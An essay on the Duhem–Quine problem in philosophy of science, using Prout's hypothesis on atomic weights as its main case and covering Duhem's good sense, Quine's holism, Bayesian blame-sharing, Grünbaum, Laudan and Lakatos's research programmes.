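# When should theory override anomalous data? Duhem, Quine, Lakatos, the Bayesians and Franklin

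## What a failed prediction refutes, and the example of Prout's hypothesis

Scientists test a theory by comparing its predictions with what they observe, but a theory seldom predicts anything by itself. To predict a planet's position on a given night from a theory of gravity, an astronomer also has to make assumptions about the masses of the other planets, the bending of light in the atmosphere and the reliability of the telescope. If the planet isn't where the astronomer predicted, the fault may lie in the theory or in any of those assumptions.

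Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who both argued that observations test groups of assumptions, never one alone. Several later thinkers tried to work out how to decide what to reject when a prediction fails. Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, judged a theory by the record of its repairs over time. Jon Dorling, and later Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, used probability theory to divide the blame between a theory and the assumptions around it. Allan Franklin, who came to philosophy from experimental physics, studied how experimenters establish that a result deserves belief.

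### What follows from a failed prediction

Let T be the theory, the central claim under test, and let A be the auxiliary assumptions, everything else needed to derive the prediction or trust the observation. Suppose T and A together entail O, the claim that a certain measurement will come out at 36, and it comes out at 35.5. Then O is false, so T and A are not both true. This conclusion, not-(T and A), is equivalent to "not-T or not-A". It doesn't establish whether T is false, A is false, or both are.

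In practice A consists of several auxiliary assumptions. If there are three, then T and the three assumptions can be true or false in sixteen combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all four are true. With ten auxiliary assumptions, it rules out one combination in 2,048.

An observation that contradicts what T and A together predict is an anomaly, E. Lakatos pointed out that scientists prefer the word "anomaly" to "refutation". When they meet one, they usually look for a hypothesis that will rescue the theory, or they leave the problem alone and work on another. Logic permits this, but it also permits dropping T at once. Anyone who blames A, however, makes a factual claim, for instance that the balance was off or the sample was impure, which others can often check.

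### Degrees of belief

Few people find the remaining possibilities equally likely, and probability theory can express how much more probable one is than another. The prior probability of a claim is one's degree of belief in it before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior probability is that degree of belief afterwards. Odds are often easier to calculate with. The odds of X, written o(X), are the probability that X is true divided by the probability that X is false.

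Suppose a householder is 80 percent sure that the battery in her smoke alarm is good (T) and, independently, 90 percent sure that the test button works (A). She presses the button and hears nothing (E). Out of 100 alarms like hers, 80 would have good batteries, and 8 of those would stay silent because the button is broken. The other 20 would have dead batteries and all stay silent. So 8 of the 28 silent alarms would have good batteries, and the posterior probability of T is 8/28, or about 0.29. The odds of T fall from 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 8/20 = 0.4.

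Bayes's theorem, the rule behind this count, is short when one writes it in odds:

posterior odds of T = prior odds of T × (probability of E if T is true ÷ probability of E if T is false)

Here that is 4 × (0.1 ÷ 1) = 0.4. The button's probability also falls, from 0.9 to 18/28, or about 0.64, because E counts against the pair. People dispute where the starting numbers come from, but not the arithmetic.

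### Prout's whole numbers

Prout's hypothesis, a case from chemistry, shows how long the choice between T and A can remain unsettled and how odd the answer can be. Philosophers often discuss it. Lakatos treated it as a research programme that made progress amid anomalies, and Howson and Urbach used it to illustrate their probability calculations.

In 1815 the English physician William Prout published an anonymous paper on the weights of atoms. Chemists couldn't weigh individual atoms at the time, so they worked out relative weights from the densities of gases and the proportions in which elements combine. Prout noticed that many of these weights were close to whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. In a second paper, in 1816, he suggested that hydrogen might be the primary matter of which everything else consists. The notes in *Elements and Atoms*, Le Moyne College's annotated collection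 of classic chemistry papers, follow the historian William Brock in separating these two ideas. Measurement could directly test the claim about multiples, which is T in what follows.

To get from T to a prediction about, say, chlorine, a chemist needs several auxiliary assumptions. The balances must be accurate. The compounds weighed must be pure and contain their elements in exact proportion. All chlorine atoms must also weigh the same, since otherwise the measured figure is only an average. John Dalton had made this last assumption one of the five postulates of his atomic theory in 1803.

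Prout reached his whole numbers partly by calculation. Hydrogen is so light that most of the weight of a filled flask is the flask itself, so Prout inferred hydrogen's density from that of ammonia, a heavier gas. Two volumes of ammonia contain three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen. With air as 1, ammonia at 0.5902 and nitrogen at 0.9722, hydrogen comes out at 0.0694. The nitrogen figure was based on the mistaken premise that air is a chemical compound with fixed proportions (it is a mixture). For chlorine, Prout started from the measured density of hydrogen chloride gas, 1.278, and raised it to 1.2845 because he supposed it was off by the same proportion as the measured figures for oxygen and nitrogen. That made chlorine exactly 36 times as dense as hydrogen.

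Carmen Giunta's *Prout's hypothesis* (2003), a set of exercises for chemistry students, lists the densities Prout quoted from other experimenters beside the ones he adopted. Dividing each density by hydrogen's gives the ratios that T is about.

| Gas | Density as measured (air = 1) | Ratio to hydrogen | Density as adjusted by Prout | Ratio to hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0.073 | 1 | 0.06944 | 1 |
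| Nitrogen | 0.969 | 13.3 | 0.9722 | 14 |
| Oxygen | 1.104 | 15.1 | 1.1111 | 16 |
| Chlorine | 2.483 | 34.0 | 2.5 | 36 |

The measured figures give T little support, but Prout's largest change to them, in the density of hydrogen, was a real improvement. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights*, credited Prout with divining that density forty years before anyone measured it with any accuracy. Prout's change to chlorine moved the ratio further from the truth. In 1815 nobody could tell which of the two changes was correct.

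Philosophers usually quote the misfits for chlorine and boron. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the Bayesian treatment of the case, gives the measured value for chlorine as 35.83, where T required 36, and for boron as 0.829, where T required 0.875. The boron figures use a scale that sets oxygen at 1 and hydrogen at 0.125, so boron should have weighed seven times as much as hydrogen but seemed to weigh about 6.6 times as much. Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson, who edited the journal that printed the papers, kept T and blamed A, attributing the differences to experimental error and adjusting the figures to fit.

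The gap for chlorine is only about half of 1 percent. According to Le Moyne College's notes, a 1 percent error in one of Prout's weighings would have changed potassium from 40 times hydrogen to 39, and an equal error in the other direction would have changed it to 41. Measurements that imprecise could neither refute T nor support it, and the lack of support was the weakest part of Prout's position. For calcium he used one chemist's analysis, which gave nearly a whole multiple, and left out another's, which did not. *The Duhem Problem* also objects that the whole-number weights that suggested T presumably came from the same equipment and techniques as the awkward ones, so a chemist who trusts the results that fit has no obvious ground for distrusting the rest.

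Thomson tried to remove the doubt with his own measurements, which he published in 1825 and which agreed with Prout's hypothesis. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analytical chemist of the day, thought the work was so bad that the kindest course was "to forget that it was ever published".

### Better measurements

If the misfits came from crude measurement, they should have shrunk as chemists learned to measure better. Some did. In 1839–40 Stas and the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas found a weight for carbon that agreed entirely with T. But chlorine still did not fit, as careful work by Jean Charles de Marignac of Geneva in the early 1840s put its weight close to 35.5. Marignac proposed to save the principle by halving the unit, so that weights would be multiples of half the weight of a hydrogen atom. In 1857 Dumas reduced the unit to a quarter.

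These repairs changed T itself, and each made it harder to refute. Any number lies within 0.125 of a multiple of 0.25, so a chemist needs very accurate measurements to detect a misfit.

Stas supplied them in 1860. He admitted that he had begun with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. For years his results contradicted one another. His atomic weight for silver agreed with T when he determined it by way of carbon, but not when he used nitrogen or chlorine. He varied his methods and purified his materials until his results were consistent, but the disagreements with T remained. Chlorine came out at 35.46, potassium at 39.13 and nitrogen at 14.04. Stas concluded that the law was "a pure illusion" and that the weights of the elements have no common divisor.

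The Genevan chemist Marignac replied within the year in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas*, and accepted that the experiments were superb. Stas had found, for example, that 100 parts of silver correspond to between 69.099 and 69.107 parts of potassium chloride, whereas whole-number atomic weights require 68.981. Marignac put the gaps between result and theory at six to eight times the scatter within each series of experiments, and at thirteen or fourteen times in two cases, though the figures he printed for silver and chlorine make it nearer three. He predicted that still better experiments would bring the results no closer to Prout's numbers.

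He nevertheless kept T, for two very different reasons. The first was that he doubted A. Repeated analyses show that the chemist works consistently, but if silver nitrate always contains slightly too much of one ingredient, every analysis of it will repeat the same error. Marignac had already shown that sulphuric acid, which chemists thought was a perfectly stable compound, becomes stable only with about 1 percent of extra water in it. He therefore wanted weights from entirely unrelated compounds. Two such routes in Stas's own work gave 107.943 and 107.924 for silver, and Marignac's earlier analyses of organic silver salts had given 107.968. These three figures span 0.044, nearly as much as the 0.057 gap between Stas's preferred value and the 108 that T required.

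It was a good argument, and it correctly held that Stas's figure for silver contained a small constant error. But the modern value is 107.87, so removing the error moves silver further from 108.

Marignac's other reason was that the weights lay too close to whole and half numbers for this to be an accident. The average distance over nine determinations was 0.056, whereas numbers scattered at random would lie on average 0.125 from the nearest whole or half number. The nine were not all independent (two are for lead), so the evidence is weaker than it looks, but it is not negligible. He compared Prout's law to the gas laws, which precise measurement had also shown to be inexact and which physicists kept because they clearly described something real. He suggested that the primordial atoms that make up an element might not weigh quite the same together as apart, but he valued this idea only as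 an illustration that such explanations were possible.

Stas also noticed that his weights for ammonium and nitrogen differed by 4.02, although ammonium contains four hydrogen atoms and so the difference should have been exactly 4. He suspected that the accepted weight of hydrogen was too low by about 1 part in 200. Marignac thought the data were not precise enough to support this, since two of Stas's own values for sulphur differed by 0.008. In this case the anomaly was genuine, because hydrogen weighs about 1.008 on that scale.

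### Atoms of unequal weight

In this dispute chemists blamed the balances, the compounds, the size of the unit or the whole idea of a common unit, but hardly anyone blamed Dalton's postulate that all atoms of an element weigh the same. The English physicist Francis Aston (1922), in *Isotopes*, thought the alternative had almost certainly occurred to someone, and gave some reasons why nobody pursued it. The idea that particles of different weight could behave identically goes against common sense. Giving up the postulate would also have left chemists with nothing definite to work with. And chemical methods could not test it, because every weighing involved an enormous number of atoms and gave only their average. Aston noted that the postulate had no positive evidence behind it, yet nobody publicly doubted it until late in the century.

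The best-known proposal came from the chemist William Crookes. In an address at Birmingham in 1886, he proposed that when chemists give calcium an atomic weight of 40, most calcium atoms do weigh 40, while some weigh 39 or 41 and a few 38 or 42. An atomic weight would then be an average, which would explain why some are fractional. Crookes believed he had evidence for this because, by repeated precipitation, he had split yttria, then thought to be the oxide of a single element, into portions that glowed with different spectra. Other chemists later showed that he had been separating a mixture of distinct elements, each with its own definite weight, so the experiment did not bear on his theory. The theory was rejected, although it was the right kind of explanation.

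Better evidence came from radioactivity. In 1906 Bertram Boltwood discovered a radioactive substance, ionium, that he could not separate from thorium by any chemical process. Other laboratories tried for years and also failed. By 1910 Frederick Soddy was arguing that there might be chemically identical elements with different atomic weights. He later named such substances isotopes, from the Greek for "same place", because they share a place in the periodic table. From 1912, J. J. Thomson's experiments on neon suggested that non-radioactive elements also have isotopes.

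Aston settled the matter with the mass spectrograph, which he developed in 1919. It sends a beam of electrically charged atoms through an electric and a magnetic field. The fields bend the paths of atoms of different mass by different amounts, so each mass leaves its own line on a photographic plate. For the first time, physicists could weigh each kind of atom in an element separately instead of averaging over all of them.

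Chlorine has two sorts, with masses close to 35 and 37. If a fraction p of the atoms are of the heavier sort, the average weight is

35(1 − p) + 37p = 35 + 2p

and setting this equal to Stas's 35.46 gives p = 0.23, or roughly one heavy atom in four. Modern measurements of the two isotopes separately give masses of 34.97 and 36.97 and shares of 75.8 and 24.2 percent, and the average is then 0.758 × 34.97 + 0.242 × 36.97 = 35.45.

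Solving for p in this way shows only that some mixture would fit, which is true of any atomic weight between 35 and 37. Testing the explanation requires measuring the shares independently and checking whether they give the right average. Aston could do this from the strength of the lines. Nickel gave lines at 58 and 60 with strengths of about 2 to 1, which makes an average of 58.67, and chemists had put its atomic weight at 58.68.

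Counting successful predictions can be misleading, as bromine shows. Its atomic weight of 79.92 is very nearly the whole number 80, and for a century this seemed to support Prout's hypothesis. Aston then found that his sample contained two isotopes, 79 and 81, in practically equal amounts, and no atoms of weight 80. The assumption that all atoms of an element weigh the same was false, but the prediction still came out right because the two isotopes' weights average to about 80.

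### What had been wrong

By 1860 the measurements were nearly right. Stas's figure for chlorine differs from the modern one by about 3 parts in 10,000, and even the early chemists' figure of 35.83 was only about 1 percent too high. The main error was the assumption that a chemically pure element contains one kind of atom. Dalton had stated this assumption openly, but chemists had stopped considering that it might be false.

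Prout's own claim held only approximately. Isotopes explain the large fractions, such as chlorine's, but not why hydrogen weighs 1.0077, as Aston gave it, on the scale where oxygen weighs 16 and the individual isotopes of other elements come close to whole numbers. On that scale four separate hydrogen atoms weigh 4.031, and a helium atom weighs 4.00. Aston proposed that particles packed tightly into a nucleus have less mass than the same particles apart, and that the difference leaves as energy when the nucleus forms. Physicists still accept this in its essentials, though since the discovery of the neutron in 1932 they have taken the nucleus to consist of protons and neutrons, rather than protons and electrons as Aston supposed. Marignac's passing suggestion about weights that do not add up was nearly right. The effect is small, but it refutes T as Prout stated it, because the lighter chlorine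 atom weighs about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom instead of 35.

So T and A were both false, which is one of the three possibilities that logic leaves open after a failed prediction. Stas was right to trust his balance but wrong to conclude that the near-whole numbers meant nothing. Chemists had generally kept Dalton's postulate and abandoned Prout's hypothesis, a decision Aston called "as wise in principle as it was wrong in fact".

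Researchers who study AI systems now face the same kind of choice. An argument from how developers trained a system may support one conclusion about its goals, while an inspection of its internal workings supports another. Either the argument or some assumption behind the inspection is wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

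## Duhem and Quine: logic does not say which assumption is wrong

The physicist and historian of physics Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) begins his argument about failed predictions by contrasting laboratory work in physics and physiology in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an extract from *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. The physiologist Claude Bernard had advised experimenters to leave their theories outside the laboratory door and report only what they saw. In physiology this is hard but possible. A physiologist who thinks that the front roots of a spinal nerve control movement and the back roots carry sensation can cut a front root, watch the animal, and describe every twitch without mentioning the theory.

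Duhem thought a physicist could not follow this advice, because the instruments depend on theory. Anyone looking at a galvanometer sees only a needle moving across a scale. To read the movement as an electric current of a certain strength, a physicist has to accept a theory of how currents move needles. Physiologists who use a thermometer also rely on such theories, but they take them on trust from physicists, while a physicist has to trust his own theories or his colleagues'.

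This does no harm when the experiment has a practical purpose. Someone who wants to light a bulb can measure the voltage of the generators without questioning the theory of electricity. But it causes trouble when the experiment is meant to test a theory, because the physicist uses a whole group of theories to derive the prediction, and uses theories again to establish whether it came true. If it didn't, at least one member of the group is false, and the experiment doesn't show which.

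One of Duhem's examples concerns polarised light, in which the vibrations all lie in one direction. Franz Neumann held that they run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener reasoned that if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the average kinetic energy of the vibrations measures the light's brightness, and that brighter light darkens a photographic plate more. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with Wiener's result if the average potential energy measures brightness instead.

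### Foucault's experiment on light in water

Duhem's best-known example is an experiment that many physicists thought had settled what light is. Light consists of tiny, fast projectiles in Newton's emission theory, and of waves in a medium called the ether in the rival theory of Huygens, Young and Fresnel. The two theories give different explanations of why light bends when it enters water.

Let i be the angle between the beam and the perpendicular in air, and r the same angle in water. The ratio sin i ÷ sin r is constant, about 1.33 for water, and physicists call it the index of refraction. On Newton's theory, the water pulls each projectile straight down as it crosses the surface. This changes its downward speed but not its sideways speed, which is v(air) × sin i before and v(water) × sin r after. Setting the two equal gives

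sin i ÷ sin r = v(water) ÷ v(air) = 1.33

so light should travel about a third faster in water than in air. On the wave theory the ratio of speeds is the other way up, v(air) ÷ v(water) = 1.33, and light should travel about a quarter slower in water.

François Arago realized that measuring the two speeds would distinguish between the theories, and Léon Foucault found a workable way to do it. He bounced light off a rapidly turning mirror, sending some of it through air and some through water. The mirror turns slightly before the light returns, so slower light ends up at a different spot. The light that went through air made a colourless spot and the light that went through water made a greenish one, and their positions showed that light travels more slowly in water.

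Arago had said in advance that this result would prove light to be a wave. Duhem had two objections. The first was that the failed prediction came from Newton's whole system of optics. The derivation above assumes that light consists of projectiles, and also that water acts on them only at right angles to the surface. The experiment shows that something in the system is false, but it may be the second assumption. Duhem did not build an emission theory that agreed with Foucault's result, but he was sure that physicists could have done so if they had thought it worth the trouble.

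Duhem's other objection was that refuting one hypothesis about light does not prove its rival, even if every other assumption is beyond doubt. Francis Bacon had described what later writers called a crucial experiment, which refutes one of two hypotheses and thereby proves the other. Geometers can argue this way because either a theorem or its contradictory must be true. But "light is a projectile" and "light is a wave in the ether" can both be false, and a physicist can never be sure of having thought of every alternative. Maxwell had already proposed that light is an electrical disturbance, and Einstein added another alternative in 1905, that light carries its energy in separate packets. In the dispute over Prout's hypothesis, too, most chemists had not considered the correct answer.

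### Good sense

Physicists do settle such questions, although logic leaves them open. Duhem imagined two physicists faced with the same failed prediction. One keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections until the theory fits, while the other changes a fundamental hypothesis. Neither can accuse the other of a logical mistake, and if both theories then agree with experiment, each physicist is entitled to be satisfied. One of them may still be unreasonable, and Duhem called the capacity to see this "good sense". It may lead us to think the bold physicist hasty for overturning a well-built theory that needed only a small repair, or the cautious one childish for propping up the "worm-eaten columns" of a collapsing building.

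If precise measurement shows that a falling weight does not accelerate quite evenly, a physicist could rebuild mechanics or blame air resistance. Duhem favored blaming the air, because the alternative would destroy a theory that accounts for a great many laws, and because such corrections had often worked. But he warned against turning this preference into a rule. For thousands of years, the law that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium seemed as certain as almost anything in physics. When Francesco Grimaldi observed diffraction, in which light spreads around the edges of objects, physicists attributed it to some source of error. Eventually they tired of doing so and gave up the law, and optics advanced rapidly.

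Duhem admitted that the reasons of good sense are vague and don't strike everyone at the same time. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the emission theory for years by adding one correction after another, while Fresnel produced new experiments against it. Biot gave up after Foucault's result. Logic did not require him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Duhem's practical advice was mostly about character. He thought vanity makes physicists too indulgent towards their own theories and too severe towards others', so they need impartiality as well as skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* adds that he expected good sense to improve with the study of history, because history shows how earlier theories succeeded and failed.

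Most recent commentators interpret good sense through Duhem's remarks about character. Shaw (2021), in *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit*, reports an emerging consensus that good sense is a virtue of individual scientists, which guides them when rival theories fit the evidence equally well. This explains why Duhem offered no rule, since we don't expect virtues such as fairness or patience to reduce to rules. But it gives little help to a third party judging a dispute. Stas and Marignac were both able and honest, and both conceded a good deal to the evidence, yet they disagreed about Prout's hypothesis.

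On a less generous reading, people can apply the label "good sense" only in hindsight. Duhem's examples give this reading some support. He approved of Biot for giving in and of the physicists who stopped explaining diffraction away, but also of those who explain away an uneven fall. In each case he already knew, or thought he knew, how things had turned out. His judgement was poor when the outcome was still open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected special relativity and the theory of the electron because they broke with the past, although few people of his time knew more history of physics than he did.

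### Quine's wider claim

Duhem limited his thesis to physics and declined to follow friends who extended it to history and theology. Half a century later, Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) extended it to all beliefs. Quine rejected the idea that each statement has its own range of experiences that would count for or against it. He argued that statements face experience "only as a corporate body". He compared human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. A conflict at the edge calls for some change inside, but many different changes would remove it.

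Suppose a woman believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, walks down it and sees none. She may conclude that there are none, but she could also conclude that she is on a different street, that she is wrong about what brick looks like, or that she is hallucinating. Quine inferred that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes to our other beliefs. He also held that no statement is safe from revision, not even the laws of logic. Some people had already proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law of the excluded middle, according to which either a statement or its negation is true.

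This goes further than Duhem, who held only that a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis is wrong. He did not claim that we can always rescue whichever hypothesis we like.

Quine thought some rescues were more sensible than others. In the same paper he wrote of our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible, which is why the woman on Elm Street gives up her belief in the brick houses and not her trust in her eyesight. In later work he turned this tendency into a maxim, "minimum mutilation", and added a second, to prefer the simpler theory. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, quotes him conceding in 1995 that nobody knows how to measure mutilation or simplicity, or how to weigh one against the other, so there is "no hope of a mechanical procedure" for choosing hypotheses.

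Even as a rough guide, the maxim of minimum mutilation has a mixed record. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the mildest repair was to add a planet to the solar system and leave Newton's theory alone, and in 1846 this led astronomers to Neptune. They tried the same repair for Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. As Gillies relates, the solution was to replace Newton's theory with general relativity, which gives an extra 42.89 seconds of arc per century, well within the limits that the astronomer Simon Newcomb had set from observation. Nineteenth-century chemists following the maxim would also have kept Dalton's false postulate of equal atoms, since so much of their chemistry rested on it.

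Quine later regretted his "needlessly strong" statement that each test is a test of the whole of science, and referred instead to clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. Verhaegh argues that this changed Quine's emphasis but not his doctrine, because he had always accepted that scientists in practice test and revise different fields separately. The smaller clusters are what matter in a real dispute, since someone investigating chlorine does not need to reconsider historical dates.

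### Three claims that people run together

The label "Duhem–Quine thesis" covers at least three claims:

- No hypothesis is tested alone, because none implies an observation without help from others.
- No hypothesis is refuted alone, because a failed prediction contradicts only the group that implied it.
- There is no principled way to share out the blame within the group.

The claim about testing is a generalisation about how sciences work. Duhem thought it was true of physics but not of every science. Quine supported it by pointing to scientific practice and the complexity of scientists' language. If we accept it, the claim about refutation follows by elementary logic.

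The claim about blame does not follow from either of the others. The philosopher Michael Strevens, who has his own formula for dividing the blame, distinguishes this claim from the claim about refutation for this reason. Someone can accept that deductive logic never picks out the false assumption and still think that the evidence makes one assumption much more likely to be false than another. Duhem himself wrote that some opinions are "perfectly unreasonable" although they contradict nothing. People who say Duhem and Quine showed that scientific judgement is arbitrary, or a matter of social interests, need the claim about blame, but they have usually argued only for the claim about refutation.

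The philosopher Elliott Sober gives an example in which the blame is easy to place. A woman who takes a pregnancy test has to assume that the test works in order to predict its result from "I am pregnant". Verhaegh reports Sober's view that she may dismiss a surprising result as a false positive or false negative, but that it would be unreasonable for her to change her opinion of how reliable such tests are. Finding that out takes a different experiment. Sober is right if the manufacturer has already tried the test on thousands of women, because one more result hardly alters the estimated error rate. But a single result can matter more for an untried instrument, such as the smoke alarm button described earlier, where one silent test noticeably lowered the probability that the button worked. Separate evidence for an auxiliary assumption is therefore what protects it from blame. Quine could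 accept all of this, since he said only that logic does not oblige the woman to blame one assumption or the other.

### Does a rescue exist, and is it reasonable?

Adolf Grünbaum (1976), in *The duhemian argument*, rejected the idea that a theory can always be rescued from contrary data. Suppose a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply O, but experimenters observe something else, O′. To keep T as part of the explanation, its defenders need new auxiliary assumptions, A′, that together with T imply O′. Grünbaum argued that logic does not guarantee that a nontrivial A′ exists, so T's defenders have to produce one in each case.

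Without the last condition, the statement "if T is true, then O′ will happen" would always meet the demand, though it explains nothing. Changing the meaning of words is another trivial way to save a hypothesis. In Grünbaum's example, someone could maintain that ordinary buttermilk is highly poisonous by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Grünbaum argued that if such manoeuvres count, anyone can save any hypothesis and the thesis is true but uninteresting. If they don't count, nobody has shown that the thesis is true. Quine replied in a letter of 1962 that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial", and that he had never advanced it as interesting in itself.

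Ariew, in *Duhem thesis*, points out that the claim Grünbaum attacked fits Quine better than Duhem. But Grünbaum's criticism does apply to one of Duhem's remarks, in which he was confident that physicists could have made an emission theory fit Foucault's result. By Grünbaum's standard, that was only a promise. Poincaré went further in his rescue of Neumann by naming both the assumption to drop and its replacement.

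Grünbaum's demand is a good one, but a failure to meet it at a given time proves little. Prout's defenders had no suitable assumption in 1860, and Crookes did not propose roughly the right one until 1886.

A defender who can't find a replacement for A may simply drop it. T is then consistent with the observation, because T no longer implies anything about what should be observed. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, agrees that this is always possible and asks what the defender loses by it. An astronomer could have protected Newton's theory from the observed orbit of Uranus by refusing to assume anything about how many planets there are. But without such an assumption the theory yields no exact orbit for any planet, so the astronomer would lose the successful predictions along with the failed one, and with them most of the reasons for believing the theory.

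Laudan objects that Quine's readers treat whatever is logically possible as reasonable. A theory may be consistent with an observation, imply it, explain it, or be supported by it, and these are four different relations. Quine's argument establishes at most that one can make any theory consistent with any observation. To show that it is rational to keep any theory, he would have had to show that every theory can be made as well supported as its known rivals. Laudan notes that it would then be as reasonable to think the Earth is flat as to think it is round, and he finds no argument in Quine for this stronger claim.

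The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* defends Quine against Laudan, who relies on principles of good reasoning to separate reasonable revisions from merely possible ones. On Quine's view, those principles are themselves part of the fabric of belief and open to revision, so a person who adopted different principles might find a different revision reasonable. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to justify scientific reasoning from the ground up, but it matters much less when the two sides of a dispute already share their standards. Stas and Marignac agreed about what makes an analysis good and about the size of the discrepancies. They disagreed about whether some compounds contained a constant impurity, which chemists could investigate.

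### Listing the assumptions

Duhem and Quine's argument leaves a scientist with the task of listing what the prediction depends on and, separately, what trust in the observation depends on. The two lists point to different possible errors. For chlorine, the observation list would have included the accuracy of the balances and the purity of the compounds, and chemists spent decades working on both. The prediction list would have included Dalton's postulate that all atoms of an element have the same weight, which almost nobody examined.

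Grünbaum's and Laudan's objections suggest asking what exactly would replace each item on the lists, and what else we would have to give up along with it. Many items can also be checked separately. A chemist can test a balance on a known weight without assuming anything about Prout's hypothesis. The check still relies on assumptions, but they are different and often safer. Duhem therefore went too far when he compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose from symptoms affecting the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and look at it.

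Duhem broke off his list of assumptions for Wiener's experiment because the rest would have taken too long to write out, and no list will include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Even a complete list does not show which assumption to suspect first. Duhem left that to good sense, and Quine left it to a maxim he could not make precise. Lakatos claimed to do better by judging each repair on what it went on to predict.

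## Lakatos: keep the theory while its repairs predict new facts

A theory facing its first anomaly has no record of repairs to judge. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, therefore assessed whole series of theories that share the same central claims. He called such a series a research programme, and it may last a century while its other assumptions change many times. In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos asked whether those changes had led to new discoveries.

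Lakatos was revising Karl Popper's view that scientists should state in advance which observations would refute a theory, and give the theory up if they made one of them. Lakatos thought hardly any good theory would survive this. Newton's theory of gravitation conflicted with much accepted evidence when it first appeared, and his followers resolved the conflicts only gradually.

### The core, the belt and the plan

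A programme's hard core is the set of claims its members refuse to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt around the core consists of auxiliary assumptions, such as the masses of the planets and how much the atmosphere bends starlight. When a prediction fails, the members blame something in the belt and change it. Lakatos called the ban on blaming the core the negative heuristic. It is a decision about how to work, and the members can reverse it. In the notation used so far, T belongs to the core and A is the belt.

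The belt includes the theories used to interpret observations. In September 1694 Newton visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, because some of Flamsteed's data disagreed with Newton's theory of the Moon. Newton explained how to reinterpret the data, and five weeks later Flamsteed wrote that he could take about 20 seconds of arc off one of his results. Newton also taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, which Flamsteed used to correct his observations. Lakatos thought such corrections were legitimate as long as they led to new predictions that came true.

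A programme also needs a plan of work, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic, because a ban on changing the core gives no guidance on what to do next. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. His own third law ruled out a fixed sun, since the planet must also pull on it, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the sun and planets a size, made them spin, and let the planets pull on one another. He started comparing the model closely with the facts only after these changes, and later he allowed for planets that bulge. Newton must have known that his early versions were false and roughly what would replace them, so a mismatch with the data would have taught him little.

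### Progress with and without success

A repair makes theoretical progress if the new version of the theory predicts something the old one did not. It makes empirical progress if some of these predictions come true. Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step, but empirical progress only "intermittently", because even a good programme may go a long time without a success. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out, a programme can progress in both ways even if experiments refute every version of it.

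Niels Bohr's theory of the atom shows both progress and decline. In 1913 Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and that an atom emits light when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. For hydrogen this gives the wavelengths λ of the light as

1/λ = R(1/n² − 1/k²)

where R is a constant and n and k are whole numbers, with k the larger. Physicists already knew the series of wavelengths for n = 2 and n = 3. Nothing in Bohr's theory limited n to those values, so it also predicted a series for n = 1, beginning at 121.5 nanometres in the ultraviolet, and others for n = 4 and n = 5. Experimenters had confirmed all three by 1924.

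Other predictions failed. For molecules made of two atoms, the theory led to a formula containing j², where j is a whole number. Measurements disagreed, so Bohr's followers replaced j² with j(j + 1). This fitted the data, but nothing in the theory explained it. As such repairs multiplied, the programme fell behind the experimental results and became what Lakatos called degenerating. Wave mechanics, a rival that began in 1924, explained both Bohr's successes and his followers' odd repairs. It also led to the discovery that electrons scatter from crystals as waves do.

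People often call a repair like j(j + 1) "ad hoc", meaning that someone made it up to deal with one difficulty. Lakatos distinguished three faults that the phrase can refer to. The worst is that the repair predicts nothing new. Marignac's proposal to halve Prout's unit has this fault. Every whole number is also a multiple of one half, so Marignac's version allows every atomic weight that Prout's allowed, and others besides. It therefore rules out fewer atomic weights and adds no predictions.

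A repair may instead make new predictions, none of which succeeds. Lakatos's example is Lorentz and FitzGerald's hypothesis that moving bodies shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, which they proposed to explain why nobody could detect the Earth's movement through the ether. On the definition that Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar gave in 1973, a repair is also ad hoc in this sense if nobody has tested its predictions yet. Every new repair therefore counts as ad hoc until at least one of its predictions succeeds.

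The remaining fault is that a repair does not fit the programme's plan, even if it predicts new facts correctly. Lakatos needed this category because otherwise progress would be too easy. A defender of Prout's hypothesis could add the claim that a certain comet will return next year, and if it did, the combined theory would have predicted a new fact. This should not count as progress, because the comet has no connection with atomic weights. But judging whether a repair fits the plan takes more discretion than checking whether a prediction came true.

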